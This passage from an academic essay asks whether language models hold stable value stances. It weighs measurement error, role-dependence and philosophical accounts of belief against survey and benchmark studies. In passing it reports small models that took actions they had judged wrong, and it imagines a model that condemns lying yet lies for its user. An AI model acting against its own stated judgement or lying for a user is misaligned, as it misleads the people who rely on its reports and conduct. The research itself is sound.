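| Judge, balanced order | 50% | 60% | 40% |

All three models have the same overall average in the original test. A researcher who reported only that average could not tell them apart.

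#### No stance, only a response to the form

Johnson argues that a language model contains "no hidden answers". Borrowing an analogy from quantum physics, Johnson says that a prompt helps produce the answer rather than uncovering one already inside the model. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) takes a similar view. It uses the term "machine culture" for regular patterns in models' behaviour that come from training and deployment, and denies that these patterns are internalised beliefs or values.

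The best evidence for this explanation comes from models whose apparent leanings disappear under better tests. The base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied split their answers nearly evenly once the researchers balanced the order of the options, and in the personality tests of Meyer and colleagues, response bias accounted for most of the differences between models. If models have no stance at all, cancelling out preferences for letters, positions and agreement should always remove any leaning that depends on what the question is about. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested don't fit this prediction, because they kept a modest leaning after similar balancing.

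A model could also have a stance without having hidden answers. A bent coin has no hidden result before someone tosses it, but it may have a fixed 70% chance of landing heads. Similarly, a model could have a steady tendency to favour divorce before any particular answer exists. Johnson's own benchmark became more reliable when it used sets of prompts instead of single ones, as a steady tendency would predict.

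#### One stance, measured with error

If a model has one stance, each answer is that stance plus an error caused by the form of the question. When the errors are independent, averaging over $n$ forms leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{form}}^2}{n}$$

The second term shrinks as researchers add forms. The first is an error shared by all the forms, such as a tendency to agree with statements, so averaging does not remove it.

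So averages should converge, but convergence alone proves little, for the reason Freeder and colleagues give. A model that guessed would also converge, on an even split. The evidence is stronger if separate sets of question forms, such as ratings, choices and free text, converge on the same point, and that point isn't where guessing or a response bias would lead.

Models can also be compared in the way Freeder and colleagues compared informed and uninformed voters. If poor questions caused all the instability, every model should be about equally unstable on the same questions. But in Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment, a change of tone barely moved one model on the cultural map and moved another a long way. Some of the instability must therefore come from the models, although the steadier one may be steady because of a habit rather than a stance.

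Predicting a model's responses is a harder test than averaging them. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For example, a model that appears to give a claim a 70% chance of being true should bet on it at even odds. Smolin concludes that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions.

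Both results concern factual beliefs, where the training text mostly points to one answer. The same text includes writing by millions of people who disagree about whether divorce is justifiable. A capable model could therefore be very steady on facts and much less steady on values, so researchers would need to repeat Smolin's test with value questions.

A confident answer can also be fragile. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stability of a belief $P$ as the share of other statements $x$, among those the model doesn't reject, for which

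$$\Pr(P \mid x) > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold for counting as a belief. In other words, it measures how often the model would keep the belief if it also took each of those other statements into account. Twelve models answered questions about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Among beliefs that a model held with equal probability, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

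The same idea could separate firm stances from fragile ones. Two models might both give "divorce is justifiable" a probability of 90%, but for one of them that probability might fall sharply as soon as the conversation mentions a wedding. But values need a more careful choice of $x$, because some information should change a judgement. For example, a couple's young children are a reason to reconsider whether they should divorce, but the user being named Fatima isn't.

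#### A different stance for each role

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, who starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the scene develops, unlike an actor with a script, who plays one fixed character. On this view, a model keeps a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

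Kovač and colleagues applied a similar idea to culture in an earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). They argue that a prompt brings out one of a model's many perspectives, and that it is a mistake to treat the model as an individual with its own values. They distinguish shifts that a user intends, such as by asking the model to answer as a particular person, from unexpected shifts caused by apparently irrelevant context. They compared four ways of inducing a perspective across 16 models.

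This explanation predicts that answers will differ between contexts but stay steady within each one. The models in *GYROval* fit the first half, since they chose the secular or self-expressive option much more often when judging behaviour than when acting as agents. An average over such contexts could describe a position the model never takes.

The explanation that a model holds different stances in different roles can fit any result. If every change of wording counts as a new role, having many stances is no different from having none. The explanation is informative only if the contexts are few and could matter to a person, and if a model's answers in each context predict its answers to new questions there. A model that is cautious whenever it acts on someone's behalf meets this standard, but one that is secular whenever the answer options are lettered does not, because the lettering would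 not matter to a person.

It is also unclear who or what would hold the stance. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole. If so, opposite stances on divorce in two conversations would be no more contradictory than two people disagreeing. But a stance would then have to last through its conversation, and the old models that Kovač and colleagues tested in 2024 often failed to keep their personas' relative values through a long chat.

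### How much inconsistency a stance can survive

Whether an inconsistent model has a stance also depends on what it means to have one. Philosophers have mostly discussed beliefs and desires, but their accounts can be extended to values.

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense in light of them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes the philosopher David Lewis's thought experiment about a man called Karl, in which we have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means from the physical facts alone. In Donald Davidson's version, we have only the facts about Karl's behaviour. Daniel Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), concluded that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the fullest sense. *AI Wellbeing* applies such accounts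 to *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

An interpretationist can tolerate a lot of inconsistency, provided no rival interpretation predicts the behaviour better. If "this model favours secular options" predicts 75% of a model's choices but "this model picks the second option" predicts 90%, the interpretationist should prefer the explanation based on position. In *GYROval*, the secular or self-expressive option usually came second, so these two interpretations make much the same predictions and the choices give little reason to prefer either.

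In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Frank DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too readily. Chalmers avoids this dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A model has a quasi-desire if it behaves as though it had the desire, whether or not it has a mind. Identifying quasi-desires is usually enough for checking how a chatbot treats a community.

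*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Eric Schwitzgebel defends this view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* and argues that it copes well with cases between believing and not believing. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) describes people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they didn't believe it. It isn't quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

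Many language models show this kind of mixed pattern. The models in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues ranked conformity near the bottom on a questionnaire but near the top in their choices. A dispositionalist needn't decide which result reveals the real value, because the mixed pattern fully describes a mixed state. A dispositionalist can also allow for abnormal conditions. A person doesn't lose a belief by saying something else under threat, so a dispositionalist could discount the answers that Röttger and colleagues obtained with prompts about lost jobs and dying grandmothers. But an ordinary request with the options reversed isn't an abnormal condition, so a dispositionalist can't discount the answers to it for that reason.

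Schwitzgebel later applied this view to machines in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that belief depends on actual and potential behaviour and experience, not on the deep structure of a mind, so robots and language models could soon count as having beliefs. If experience is essential, however, a model that behaves exactly as a believer would might still lack beliefs.

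*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a narrower test, also taken from Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so, in the same or similar words, when asked directly. The test allows very little inconsistency. GPT-3.5 would have no belief about whether sex outside marriage is immoral, since its answer depended on whether Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts" or its "view". But the test doesn't measure conduct, so a model that always condemned lying and then lied for its user would still count as believing that lying is wrong.

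*Representationalists* look for an internal state that causes the behaviour. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, criticises Schwitzgebel's account and contrasts it with this deeper kind of account. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a representation inside a language model must meet to count as belief-like. On this view, a model that answers inconsistently could still represent a value, because a preference for the letter A could interfere with how it answers. Consistent answers aren't enough to show that it represents one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

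A "steady tendency to favour one side" is a dispositional definition, which suits the purpose because communities are affected by what a system does. An internal representation of their values would be of no use to them if it never affected the system's behaviour.

### Which community-relative targets need a stance

If most people in a country disapprove of divorce, an AI system could follow that country's values in at least three ways. When asked for its own opinion, it could answer as people there would. When asked what people there think, it could describe their views accurately. Or it could act in ways they find acceptable, for example when a user there wants help telling their parents about a separation. Each of these requires some things to stay the same and others to change.

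| Target | Should stay the same when | Should change when |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers match the community | the question has a new format or wording | the community's views change, or the system serves another community |
| Represents the community on request | the request has a new format or wording | the request names another community, or a topic on which its priorities differ |
| Acts acceptably in the community | the user makes the same request in other words | the situation or the local norms change |

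#### Matching a divided community

The default-answer target comes closest to requiring a stance, but whether it does depends on what "match" means. If the system should give the typical answer, it needs a steady tendency to give that answer. If it should reproduce the whole distribution of opinion, a firm stance prevents it from doing so. In a country that splits 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer misrepresents 40% of the people. A model that varied its answers in the right proportions would match the country perfectly, though it would contradict itself from one conversation to the next. Such a model would need to keep the probability of each answer steady across conversations.

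Matching a community's survey answers is also difficult because they can change with the wording. To match Americans in 1940, a model would need to oppose speeches against democracy 54% of the time when asked whether to forbid them, and up to 75% of the time when asked whether to allow them. Forbidding and not allowing are logically the same, so a perfectly consistent model could not match both results. It therefore makes sense to stop treating one survey percentage as the community's value. Zaller and Feldman read a poll as showing the balance of people's considerations, and this balance is a better target than the percentage under any one wording.

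The choice of wording is then partly political. When a medical research society in Michigan wanted a survey on experiments with animals from pounds, Schuman agreed to run it only if an opponent of the practice helped to write the questions. The two sides settled all but two of their disagreements. For those two, Schuman gave each side's wording to half of the sample, and in one case the wording clearly changed the result. Developers who want to align a system with a divided community could use the same procedure.

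#### Speaking and acting without a stance

The other two targets don't require a stance. An anthropologist can describe a village's views on marriage without sharing them. A visiting doctor can respect local customs about who should hear a diagnosis first without thinking them better than the customs at home. Similarly, a model could represent Saudis and Americans equally well with no opinion of its own on the matters that divide them. In the audit by Asseri and Asseri, JEV's answers for the two countries differed in the same overall direction in all eight formats. That result required stable knowledge, or at least stable assumptions, about the two countries, but it didn't require JEV to favor either one.

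Good representation does require the answers to be insensitive to form. If $h$ is the community's average answer and $y_f$ the model's answer under form $f$, the average squared error over all the forms is

$$\overline{(y_f-h)^2} = (\bar y-h)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y_f)$$

The variance on the right is the error from instability, and the other term is the error from being wrong on average. Suppose a community's average answer on divorce is 3, and a model answering on its behalf gives 6 under one wording and 5 under another. The total error is 6.5, but instability accounts for only 0.25 of it, so making the model perfectly consistent would barely help the community.

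One reply is that consistent conduct still requires a stable disposition. The visiting doctor consistently respects local customs because the doctor is committed to doing so. A model that followed a community's norms only when the user phrased a request in a certain way would not be acting acceptably. To act acceptably, a model would need a lasting tendency to work out which community it is dealing with, recall the relevant norm and act on it. On a dispositional or interpretationist account, this tendency is something like a value.

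The reply is right that a model needs a stable disposition to adapt its conduct to each community. But that disposition is respect for local norms, and a model can have it without leaning either way on divorce. The model therefore does not need a stable stance on the questions that divide cultures.

In practice, the two are hard to keep apart, because norms don't cover every case and sometimes conflict. A user's parents may expect one thing and the user's friends another, and no survey can settle whose expectations count more when the user asks for help with a letter. The model is then likely to fall back on its own default leaning. A model with strong secular defaults could therefore serve a religious community well when the community's norms are clear, but badly when they are missing or in conflict.

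Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Two of the small models Reblitz-Richardson tested sometimes took actions they had judged wrong. A similar model could describe a community's norms accurately and still break them under pressure, so how well a model represents a community is weak evidence of how it will act.

### What training on a written character could change

If acceptable conduct needs a steady disposition, developers can try to train one. Some train their models on a written description of the character they want, or on a *constitution*, which sets out principles for the model's behaviour. Whether this makes answers about values steadier has to be tested, and each of the three explanations suggests a different result. If a model has no stance, the training may add another habit, such as a stock phrase about respecting all cultures. If it has one stance, the training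 could change that stance or make the model's answers reflect it with less error. If it has a stance for each role, the training might make one character dominant, so that the model expresses the same values whether it is advising, judging or acting.

In experiments, other kinds of later training have made models steadier in some ways and less steady in others. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, chat models trained with human feedback were less affected than their base versions by wordings that sway people, but more affected by typing errors. Where errors significantly affected both versions, the chat model changed more in 23 of 29 cases, and its changes averaged 81% larger. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* reports that instruction-tuned Mistral models gave about as logically coherent answers as the base models. Later training also seems to affect the gap between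 judgement and action, which Reblitz-Richardson detected in only one of two models built on the same base. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a written character.

To isolate the effect of a constitution, researchers could train two copies of one base model on constitutions that differ on a single cultural question, such as whether the individual or the family should come first. As a control, they could give a third copy the same amount of training on a document that doesn't mention the question. If the first two copies' answers shifted in opposite directions and the shifts persisted across formats, languages and roles, the training would have given them stances. If the copies differed only on questionnaires, they might have learned to recognise the topic and recite the document, much as Song and colleagues suspect models do with obvious survey items.

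Researchers would also have to account for the content of the model's constitution. If a constitution succeeded in making a model present both sides of controversial questions, the model would decline to choose a side. A forced-choice test could then produce weak and changeable answers, even if the model followed its principles in every ordinary conversation.
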